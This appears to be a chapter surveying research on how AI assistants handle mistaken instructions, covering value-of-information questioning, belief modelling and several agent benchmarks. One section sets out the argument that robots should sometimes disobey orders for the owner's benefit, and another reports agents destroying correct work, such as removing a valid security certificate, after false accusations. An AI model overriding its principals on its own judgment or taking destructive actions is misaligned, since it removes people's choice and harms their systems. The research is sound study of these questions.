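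In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a game in which a human and an AI system each see part of a situation, and the system can act, wait for the human's decision or shut down. They prove that if either player can tell the other everything it has seen, the one who is told can make the decision alone without any loss. In the coin example, the speaker knows the goal and the assistant knows the locks, so the assistant can either correct the speaker and let them decide, or ask about the goal and decide itself. The proof assumes a perfectly rational human, but a real speaker may be too sure of the blue lock to believe the correction.

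### Which question to ask

Asking "Do you want the blue key?" is useless here because the answer can't change what the assistant should do. A speaker who wants silver will say yes, and so will one who wants gold but has mixed up the locks. Only someone who said "blue" by accident will say no. With a 30% prior, a yes leaves the probability that the speaker wants gold at 63%, and a no raises it to 90%. The assistant should bring the red key in both cases, so asking wastes 2 steps.

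| Question | Expected waste after the answer | Including the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| "Do you want the blue key?" | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| "What colour is the gold room's lock?" | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| "Which coin do you want?" | 0 | 2 |

Asking about the lock reveals what the speaker believes, and combining that belief with the request makes the goal almost certain. But this question tests for only one mistake, whereas "Which coin do you want?" works whatever the speaker is mistaken about. Asking whether the speaker wants the blue key is useless on its own, but it becomes useful after a correction. If the speaker answers yes to "The gold room has a red lock. Do you still want the blue key?", they want the silver coin.

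According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no positive value as a source of information if the answer would change neither the assistant's beliefs nor the value of anything it might do or be allowed to do. It may still be polite to ask.

An assistant that assumes an accurate speaker expects "Do you want the blue key?" to settle the matter just as well as "Which coin do you want?", because it attributes any conflict between the request and the goal to a slip. Some planners, such as the one in *Bridging Commonsense Reasoning and Probabilistic Planning via a Probabilistic Action Language* (2019), also assign different penalties to "which" questions and confirmations. If the penalty for a confirmation were only 1 step, the accurate-speaker assistant would choose to confirm, hear a sincere yes and become certain of the wrong goal.

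### Planning for the answer

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule for deciding whether a question is worth asking:

net value of q = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b) − c

b is the assistant's current probabilities, b_y is what they would become after answer y, V is the expected value of the best action under those probabilities, and c is the penalty for asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts. Asking "Which coin do you want?" cuts the expected waste from 3.5 steps to zero and carries a penalty of 2 steps, so its net value is 1.5 steps.

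CLIPS can't make this calculation because its Q-MDP rule assumes that the goal will soon be known anyway, and so assigns no value to the information gained by asking. Here it would choose to pause for one step, which it scores as 1 wasted step, rather than ask the question, which it scores as 2. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) says that methods of this kind work quite well when the actions that earn rewards also happen to provide information.

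Planning over beliefs means working out what the assistant would know after each option. If it pauses for one step to watch where the speaker walks, it will learn something but not everything, and the expected waste, including the pause, is 3.0. So watching is better than fetching a key at once but worse than asking.

This kind of planning needs rapidly more computation as it looks more steps ahead. The robot in *INVIGORATE* (2021), which picks objects out of clutter, searches up to three steps ahead to choose between asking and grasping. *MIGU* (2026) allows one question and then acts. It also keeps only the most probable interpretations, stopping once their combined probability reaches 90%. A cutoff like this could exclude a rare mistake. If one speaker in 20 mixes up the locks, then after a request for the blue key there is a 90.25% chance that the speaker wants silver and has the locks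 right. The robot would then discard every other explanation, including the possibility that the speaker mixed them up.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to requests in open-ended language. Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on CLIPS, is a coauthor. The system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean and weigh how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR worked from examples of users' preferences. It satisfied 59% of the hidden preferences when the examples included the user it was helping and 56% when they didn't. An assistant that always asked scored about 6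 percentage points lower, and one trained for the task scored 13 to 15 points lower while asking about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

REVOIR also asked fewer clarifying questions when users could correct it afterwards. In a test with ambiguous questions, allowing corrections reduced the total number of clarifying questions and corrections REVOIR needed, but increased the total for every other method. When set to reason at length without REVOIR's calculation, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers were less accurate.

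Relying on later corrections makes sense for an ambiguous request, because users can see at once that they have the wrong thing. It is riskier for a mistaken request. The speaker who asked for the blue key will accept it and won't notice the mistake until the key fails to open the gold room. REVOIR looks only one step ahead and has been tested only with simulated users, who knew what they wanted.

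### Stakes and second chances

A question that fully reveals the goal is worth asking if:

chance of being wrong × loss if wrong > cost of asking

If the wrong key wastes 10 steps and asking a question takes 2, the assistant should ask when it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the wrong key would jam the lock and waste 100 steps, the threshold falls to 2%. But a lower threshold doesn't help much if the assistant's model doesn't allow for the speaker's mistake. After a second request for the blue key, the estimated chance of being wrong under the accurate-speaker model is 1.1%, so the assistant still wouldn't ask.

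Dong and colleagues tested the effect of stakes with two guessing games in which each question deducted 0.05 points. A correct guess earned 1 point for an animal and 10 for a medical diagnosis. In the medical game, their method kept asking for several rounds after a method with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. Across all their tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did badly when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked would have scored 0. The method depends on the language model's probability estimates, which were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

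The loss from a wrong guess is larger when the action can't be undone. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave: a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI recommends that the assistant work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and ask where appropriate. Moving the files into a folder would have been a safer guess, since the user could move them back.

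Sometimes the assistant can hedge. If picking up the red key as well took one extra step, the assistant could bring both keys without asking. The speaker would try the blue key in the gold room, find that it didn't turn, and use the red one.

### The argument for disobedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that a robot should sometimes disobey for its owner's benefit. In their model, a human gives an order in each round, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The human knows what they value but sometimes gives a poor order by chance. The robot uses all the orders so far to infer the human's values, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its autonomy advantage is the expected reward it gains over simply obeying:

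Δ = E[ R(robot's action) − R(ordered action) ]

They prove that Δ is never negative for a robot with the right model. The robot always has the option to obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. To gain anything, it must sometimes disobey, and it should obey every order only if the human never makes mistakes. For example, if someone has asked for the red key nine times and then says "blue" on the tenth visit to the same room, a robot that remembers the earlier orders can bring the red key.

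In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best. It eventually gained more from helping error-prone people, but took longer to learn what they wanted.

The argument assumes that the speaker's errors are random and independent. A speaker who has mixed up the locks repeats the same error, so the robot ends up bringing the blue key, just as an obedient one would. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes the underlying point that the proof requires the robot to have the correct posterior. If the model is wrong, departing from orders can make the human worse off.

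Milli and colleagues examined how some wrong models affect a robot's behavior. A robot that picks the values under which the human's orders are most probable behaves the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. A robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about disobeys too often and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. If the model instead includes irrelevant considerations, the robot is more obedient than necessary at first but eventually reaches its full advantage over the blindly obedient robot. Designers should therefore err on the side of including extra considerations.

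They also propose a test for missing considerations. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have followed each order if that order were its only evidence. A robot with the right model should find that it would have followed nearly all of them, so if the rate is low, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved the results when considerations were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. The test wouldn't detect the mixed-up locks, because a request for the blue key fits the goal of silver.

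Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This limits the harm a robot can do with a bad model, but it doesn't get the speaker the gold coin when the instruction is mistaken.

### What overruling the speaker can cost

Modelling beliefs gives the assistant a reason to bring the red key when the speaker asks for the blue one, so it can overrule speakers who are right. With a 30% prior, about 34 in every 100 speakers who ask for the blue key and step towards the gold room want silver and have the locks right. An obedient assistant would bring them the blue key they need, but one that brings the red key wastes 10 steps of their time.

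If the assistant misjudges what the speaker believes, the error can also affect later requests. After the step towards the gold room, the assistant puts the chance of a mix-up at 59%. Suppose it carries that figure over to a new task with the same locks, and the speaker again asks for the blue key. The probability that the speaker's goal is silver is now only 42% before the speaker has moved, so the assistant would overrule the request at once, even if the speaker had been right about the locks all along.

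The assistant may be the one who is wrong about the locks. If it says "The gold room has a red lock", the speaker can reply that someone repainted it this morning. Silently bringing the red key gives the speaker no chance to correct the assistant first.

Overruling the speaker also takes the choice away from them, and they may want the blue key for a reason outside the model, such as lending it to a friend. Dong and colleagues say that users should be able to decline a question and proceed on their own judgment, and the same presumably applies to a correction. The expected-waste table doesn't count being overruled as a loss, but we can add it. If being overruled bothers the speaker as much as losing 3 steps, the expected waste for the red key rises from 3.5 to 6.5, the same as for the blue key, while speaking first stays at 2.

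### Choosing when to speak

In a house full of objects, an assistant can't mention every fact the person might have wrong. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, describe an assistant that speaks only if the information would change someone's plan. It estimates what the person knows from what they could have seen, and calculates what they would do with and without each fact:

value of sharing a fact = difference between the two plans − cost of speaking

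The difference is zero if the person would act the same way regardless, and grows as the plans diverge. It is measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the person's actions. To decide whether to ask a question, the assistant makes a similar calculation for facts the person may know. If nothing it could say or ask has a positive value, it stays silent. In one example, it sees someone open the fridge while looking for plates and says that the plates are on the coffee table.

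Ying and colleagues use the size of a change in plan as a stand-in for how much a remark helps, because the remark's effect on the whole task is hard to estimate. But a big change may bring no improvement, since a fact could switch someone between two equally good routes.

In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated person and the assistant worked in separate rooms and had to finish hot dishes at the same time. The total penalty, which counted steps, remarks and cold food, averaged 58 with GOMA, 65 with no communication and 72 with an assistant that gave routine progress reports. In simulated household tasks, GOMA made the pair 56% faster than the person working alone.

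Twelve people also tried the household version with each of several assistants. They rated GOMA highest for helpfulness and for understanding their goal, and they stopped paying attention to an assistant that made too many irrelevant remarks. The study was small, but it suggests that an unnecessary correction may lead people to ignore the next one, an effect the 2-step penalty leaves out.

GOMA mostly fills gaps in what people know. It starts by assuming that the person doesn't know where anything is, and it uses what they say to update its own estimate of the state of the world, so a person's confident mistake could make that estimate wrong.

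*MindHelper* sets a stricter standard for stepping in. A robot watches events in a simulated home and should act on a person's false belief only once it blocks what the person is doing. The accompanying system, MindClaw, keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. At each moment, a program called the trigger decides whether to update the table, reason about the person's beliefs, act or do nothing.

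MindClaw stepped in at the right time in 36% of the episodes that called for help and stayed silent in 99.9% of those that didn't. Its task completion rate was only 14%. GPT-5.4, connected directly to the simulator, scored 11% for timely help and 4% for task completion. A high score for silence means little on its own, since one of the other models scored 100% by never acting. Without its table of beliefs, MindClaw completed no tasks.

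When someone is looking for an apple, an assistant can reasonably wait until a false belief gets in the way before correcting it, because the person would only look in the wrong place. In the coin example, the assistant would wait until the speaker had tried the blue key on the gold room's lock, and the 10 steps would already be wasted. Under GOMA's rule, the assistant would speak earlier, but only if it knew about the mistake. Like PIP-ToM, GOMA could miss a mistake caused by forgetting.

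## How do current AI assistants handle mistaken instructions?

An assistant can correct a mistaken instruction only if it notices the mistake, and coding assistants usually don't. Ruan and colleagues examined conversations from SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and AI coding agents. Nearly half of the instructions were flawed, and the agents recognised and adapted to the problem in only 19.1% of those cases.

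### Real coding sessions

Ruan and colleagues excluded conversations that followed a template, then randomly picked 100 of the remaining conversations that had more than eight turns. Annotators with strong software engineering skills read each one along with the available information about the project, and judged whether the user's instruction covered what the task required. They rated 53 instructions complete and correct, 24 incomplete, 14 incorrect, and 9 both incomplete and incorrect.

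The total of 47% therefore mixes two kinds of flaw. In this study, an incorrect instruction contains a wrong requirement, a wrong assumption or a request for the wrong implementation. This is close to what we mean by a mistaken instruction, and it applies to 23 of the 100 sessions. The instructions in the other 24 are more like asking for one red key when getting the gem requires two.

The annotators traced 25 of the 47 flaws to the user's limited view of the project. They traced another 17 to preferences, experience or expertise that led the user to a wrong assumption, and 5 to something else. Following the instruction to the letter would not have been enough in any of the 47 sessions, and in 19 of them it could not have met the real requirements at all. The agents responded as follows:

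| What the agent did | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction literally | 22 | 46.8% |
| Asked a question, but within the user's mistaken framing | 16 | 34.0% |
| Recognised the gap and acted on it | 9 | 19.1% |

The 16 questions in the middle row may clear up an ambiguity, but, like "Do you want the blue key?", they don't correct a false belief.

The 19.1% comes from only 47 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. Ruan and colleagues don't say how many of the nine successes involved an incorrect instruction. Even if all nine did, the agents would have handled only 39% of the incorrect instructions well.

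The share of flawed instructions in the study is probably higher than in coding requests generally. Sessions that go smoothly may end within a few turns, and the study excluded sessions that short. The annotators also had the whole conversation, so they may have spotted flaws that nobody could have seen when the user gave the instruction.

### A benchmark of false beliefs

Real sessions rarely include a record of what the user believed, so Ruan and colleagues wrote the beliefs for their benchmark, BASIS, with the help of a language model. They adapted material from existing datasets into 390 cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about education and 70 about culture. In each case, the user makes a request based on a false belief. The programmer who wants to reinstall a package is one of these users.

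In another example, a Western cook is making Chinese hot pot and has a jar of sesame paste. The cook is used to stock cubes and instant miso, and asks for help dissolving the paste in a large pot of boiling water to make the soup. But sesame paste is oily and doesn't dissolve in water, and in this dish it is a dipping sauce. InternLM, an older model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 explained that the paste wasn't a soup stock and suggested another way to make one.

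The tested model receives the request and what the user has seen. In some versions, it also receives the first 5 or all 10 turns of an invented history of the user's earlier attempts. It isn't told what the user believes or what is actually true, and it can't look anything up. An assistant with access to the programmer's computer could check which Python environment was active, but the tested model can only suspect the problem and propose a solution.

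Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of asking for that solution. In the separate version, the model describes the user's belief, describes their background and solves the problem in three separate calls, so the solution doesn't draw on the other two answers. In the guided version, the model gets a single prompt to infer the belief and background and use them in its solution. The table shows the solution scores out of 100, averaged over the four subjects.

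| Model | Separate | Guided | Guided, 5 turns of history | Guided, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 60.4 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 61.5 |

The guided prompt helped all three models on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most. However, Claude Sonnet 5's score for the preference cases fell from 31.9 to 27.5.

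The history helped more than the prompt, as the earlier chapters would suggest, because you often can't tell from a request alone whether the user has a false belief or an unusual goal. But the history also includes the user's failures, and by the tenth turn the cook has tried more heat, more stirring and soy sauce, and has already spoiled the soup. A helper who needs that much evidence will often be too late to prevent the mistake.

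### Does it help to think about the speaker's beliefs?

Ruan and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step in the ordinary way, to check whether any prompt for more thought would improve the answers. With ordinary reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.0, barely above its 24.4 in the separate version and well below its 37.5 when guided to consider the user's beliefs. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, scored 20.7 with ordinary reasoning and 31.2 with the guided prompt.

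The models could often identify what the user believed without using it in their solutions. When Ruan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol separately about the user's beliefs in the software cases, it scored 57, but its solutions to the same cases scored 24. The two scores come from different checklists, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a model can answer questions about a user's beliefs well and still accept the user's request as stated.

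In a further experiment, the researchers supplied the user's belief and background themselves. Correct information generally improved the solutions. When they swapped in the belief and background of a user from another case, every model's average score fell. The models were therefore responding to the content of the belief. However, this test is fairly easy, because a belief about sesame paste is obviously out of place in a request about Python. A plausible but wrong guess about the right user would be a harder and more realistic test.

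Ruan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to train the small model Qwen3-8B to state the user's belief and background before giving a solution. With 10 turns of history, training raised its average solution score from 31.6 to 41.1. Its score on the culture cases rose from 24.8 to 33.8, although the training data contained no cases about culture.

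In one software case, a developer couldn't connect to a database from the command line and asked the model to rewrite the file paths of the security certificates. The original model also attributed the failure to the paths. The trained model identified that the program never passed on the certificate settings, so rewriting the paths wouldn't help. The researchers chose this example afterwards from five runs because it showed a clear contrast, so it illustrates the change but not how often it happens.

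The benchmark's scoring method makes the gains hard to interpret. One language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned the correct answer for each case into a checklist, and another, Qwen3.8-27B, judged which items each response met. The judge agreed well with human experts, on 83% to 87% of a sample of 300, but it was also one of the models being tested. More importantly, the instructions for writing the checklists require a response to explicitly refute any misconception. A prompt about the user's beliefs encourages a model to mention the misconception, which may raise its score even if its practical advice stays the same.

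All 390 users in BASIS are also mistaken, so it can't show how often the guided prompt would make an assistant doubt a user who is right. If every speaker in a test had mixed up the locks, an assistant that always brought the red key would score very well.

Ruan and colleagues found a similar benefit on HiddenBench, a test with fixed correct answers. Several agents each hold part of the information needed for a decision and have to pool it. Telling the agents to consider what the others might know or believe raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 67.4 to 75.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 71.5 to 79.2. The test doesn't include mistaken instructions, but the gain doesn't depend on a judge's preference for answers that refute misconceptions.

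*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) makes a model consider beliefs by using a program that goes through a story step by step and separately records what is true, what each character could observe and what each one therefore believes. The program then rejects any answer that would require a character to know something they hadn't seen. On five sets of questions about characters' beliefs, goals and actions, GPT-5.4 answered 72.6% correctly on its own, 77.7% when a prompt told it to organise its reasoning around observations, beliefs and goals, and 95.6% with the program. The same prompt made some smaller models worse, including Qwen3-8B, which fell from 51.9% to 37.8%.

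UserHarness with its best model also did 13.5 percentage points better than AutoToM, the inverse-planning method mentioned earlier. But the questions come with a written story and often a short list of possible answers, and the program has rules about who can observe what. An assistant in a real room would have none of this help, so the result doesn't show that inverse planning is worse for an assistant.

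Neither study tests CLIPS or the extended version that evaluates beliefs and goals in pairs. The guided prompt produces a description of the user's belief in words. It doesn't use a planning model or assign probabilities to the alternatives, so the assistant can't use the description to calculate whether a question is worth the delay. The BASIS results support the general idea that an assistant should consider what the speaker believes, but they don't show whether CLIPS's method of calculating those beliefs would work with real users.

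### Taking the user's word for it

Current assistants don't always distinguish what a user says from what is true. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that customer-service agents sometimes accept a user's description of a device even when they have a tool to check it. For instance, if a user says that a phone's settings are fine, the agent might look for the fault elsewhere without checking them.

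Xie and colleagues found this by searching for users whom agents handle badly. One language model played the user, and another repeatedly rewrote that user's manner to make the agent fail more often. For example, the rewritten user might give few details or reveal one need at a time. The search excluded users who made the task impossible. On telecom support tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 81.5% with an ordinary simulated user to 56.2% with the rewritten one. The researchers repeated the search for six other agents, whose success rates on these tasks fell by 13 to 40 percentage points.

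To see what had gone wrong, the researchers compared 139 pairs of conversations in which GPT-5.4 completed a task with the ordinary user and failed the same task with the rewritten one. Trusting unchecked reports was one of six recurring errors, and it often occurred when the user gave little information or didn't correct the agent's wrong assumption. The researchers selected these pairs for their failures, so the sample doesn't show how common the error is in everyday use. The failures seem to be the agents' fault, since human reviewers found an identifiable agent error in 143 cases from a separate sample of 150.

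The rules for the simulated users leave out some of the people we are most interested in, those who sincerely misremember an important fact and keep repeating it. A simulated user may insist on a wrong diagnosis, but if it persistently misstates an important fact from its brief, the researchers count this as a simulator error and discard the conversation.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) study a more damaging kind of false report in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. An agent finishes a task correctly and is then wrongly told that its work caused a problem. In one case, an infrastructure manager says a website's security certificate is wrong and asks the agent to sort it out. The agent finds no replacement and recognises that removing the certificate would disable secure connections to the site, but removes it anyway.

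The benchmark contains 365 such tasks. The agent has records that support the existing work, but it can't access the facts that would settle the matter, which may be in a supplier's system, for example. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The accusation includes no remedy, so any damage comes from the agent's own choice of how to respond.

Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in the coding tool Claude Code. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60.1% of its runs. The models' responses varied a good deal. In one task, an account manager says that a client's system collects files from a different location. GLM-5.2 reversed its earlier work, while Claude Sonnet 5 replied, "Holding. No new facts since round one." Agents were more likely to damage work they had just completed than work that came with saved evidence.

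This benchmark measures damage directly, whereas BASIS relies on a language model to judge the agent's answer. In the certificate task, a program attempts 60 secure connections after the agent has finished and counts how many fail.

Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it. Stronger models often found the evidence supporting the work but damaged it anyway. As in BASIS, having the right information didn't ensure that the model used it. An automatic check on the agent's actions reduced the damage by 74%, but it relied on signals from the benchmark that an ordinary user's system might not have.

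Some of these accusations represent deliberate attacks, and others represent honest mistakes by colleagues or misleading records. The agent can't tell which it is facing, but in these tasks it doesn't need to, because asking for evidence is right in both cases. The agents here changed things that nobody had specifically asked them to change, which is the opposite of the problem in the coding sessions, where agents did too little beyond what the user had asked for.

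### Robots with wrong directions

Robot navigation researchers were testing flawed instructions before most of this work on language-model agents. *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated robots in indoor scenes on directions with words changed, such as "left" swapped for "right", or a room or piece of furniture replaced with a neighbouring room or a different piece. Up to three such errors cut the success rates of the leading methods by as much as 25%.

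They then tested BEVBert, the best navigation method at the time, on each kind of error separately, using only routes whose directions contained suitable words. The next table shows how far BEVBert's success rate fell, as a share of its rate with correct directions. It also shows how well a program they built detected the errors by comparing the directions with what the robot had seen. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

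| Error | Fall in success | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 19% | 0.58 |
| Wrong object | 8% | 0.74 |
| Wrong room | 7% | 0.80 |
| Wrong room and object | 11% | 0.91 |
| All three | 31% | 0.94 |

A wrong turn was the most harmful single error and also the hardest to detect. If the directions mention a sofa that the robot never passes, that is some evidence of a mistake, but a wrong turn can lead through ordinary rooms. In the original data, before the researchers had changed anything, the program flagged 25 of the 1,839 sets of directions, and 8 of those were wrong.

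In *I2EDL* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024), the same team let the robot ask about possible errors during the journey. The robot points to part of the instructions, names the word that may be wrong and asks whether there is an error. Half of the sets of instructions contained no errors. The robot asked 0.9 questions per journey, and its success rate rose from 55.4% to 56.1%. With correct instructions from the start, the rate would have been 60.1%, so the questions recovered about a seventh of the loss. When the error was in a direction word such as "left", they recovered none of it. A robot that asked about a random word at every step from the fourth onwards did slightly better, at 56.4%, but asked 3.7 questions per journey.

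These figures may still overstate how well the method works. The simulated user knows the right word and supplies it whenever the robot points close enough to the wrong one, as someone would after a slip of the tongue. Taioli and colleagues also had in mind people who misremember a building, but such a person would say that the doubted word was correct.

A mismatch between the directions and the surroundings can also result from the robot's own error. *AVERT-VLN* (2026) adds a monitor that compares the two and lets the robot ask a person for guidance when it seems to have gone off track. This improved the success rates of three navigation systems. But a robot that accurately follows a wrong direction may still appear to be on track.

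In a more recent test, *VLN-NF*, the robot has to discover that the speaker was wrong about where something is. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote half of the instructions to ask for an object that wasn't in the room the speaker named. The robot should go to that room, search it properly and report that the object isn't there. Its score, out of 100, depends on reaching the room, searching it thoroughly without wasted movement and giving the right answer. A standard trained method scored 4.2, two agents based on older language models scored 1.0 and 1.5, and the researchers' method scored 6.1. The scores are low partly because a robot that fails at any one stage gets zero for that journey, but the robots also tended to stop searching too soon.

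Su and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people trying to recall an object's location got it wrong about one time in seven (14%). This is one of the few measured rates that could serve as a prior for a speaker's mistakes. It is just below the one-in-six chance at which the assistant in the coin example should switch to the red key after seeing one step. Nobody has shown that people mix up locks as often as they misremember where objects are, and the rate must vary with how well they know the place.

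Reporting that an object is missing also leaves the speaker's goal unmet. In Su and colleagues' example, someone sends a robot to the kitchen for a plate that is actually in the lounge or the car. The test ends when the robot reports from the kitchen that the plate is missing, and it gives no credit for looking in the lounge or asking where else the plate might be.
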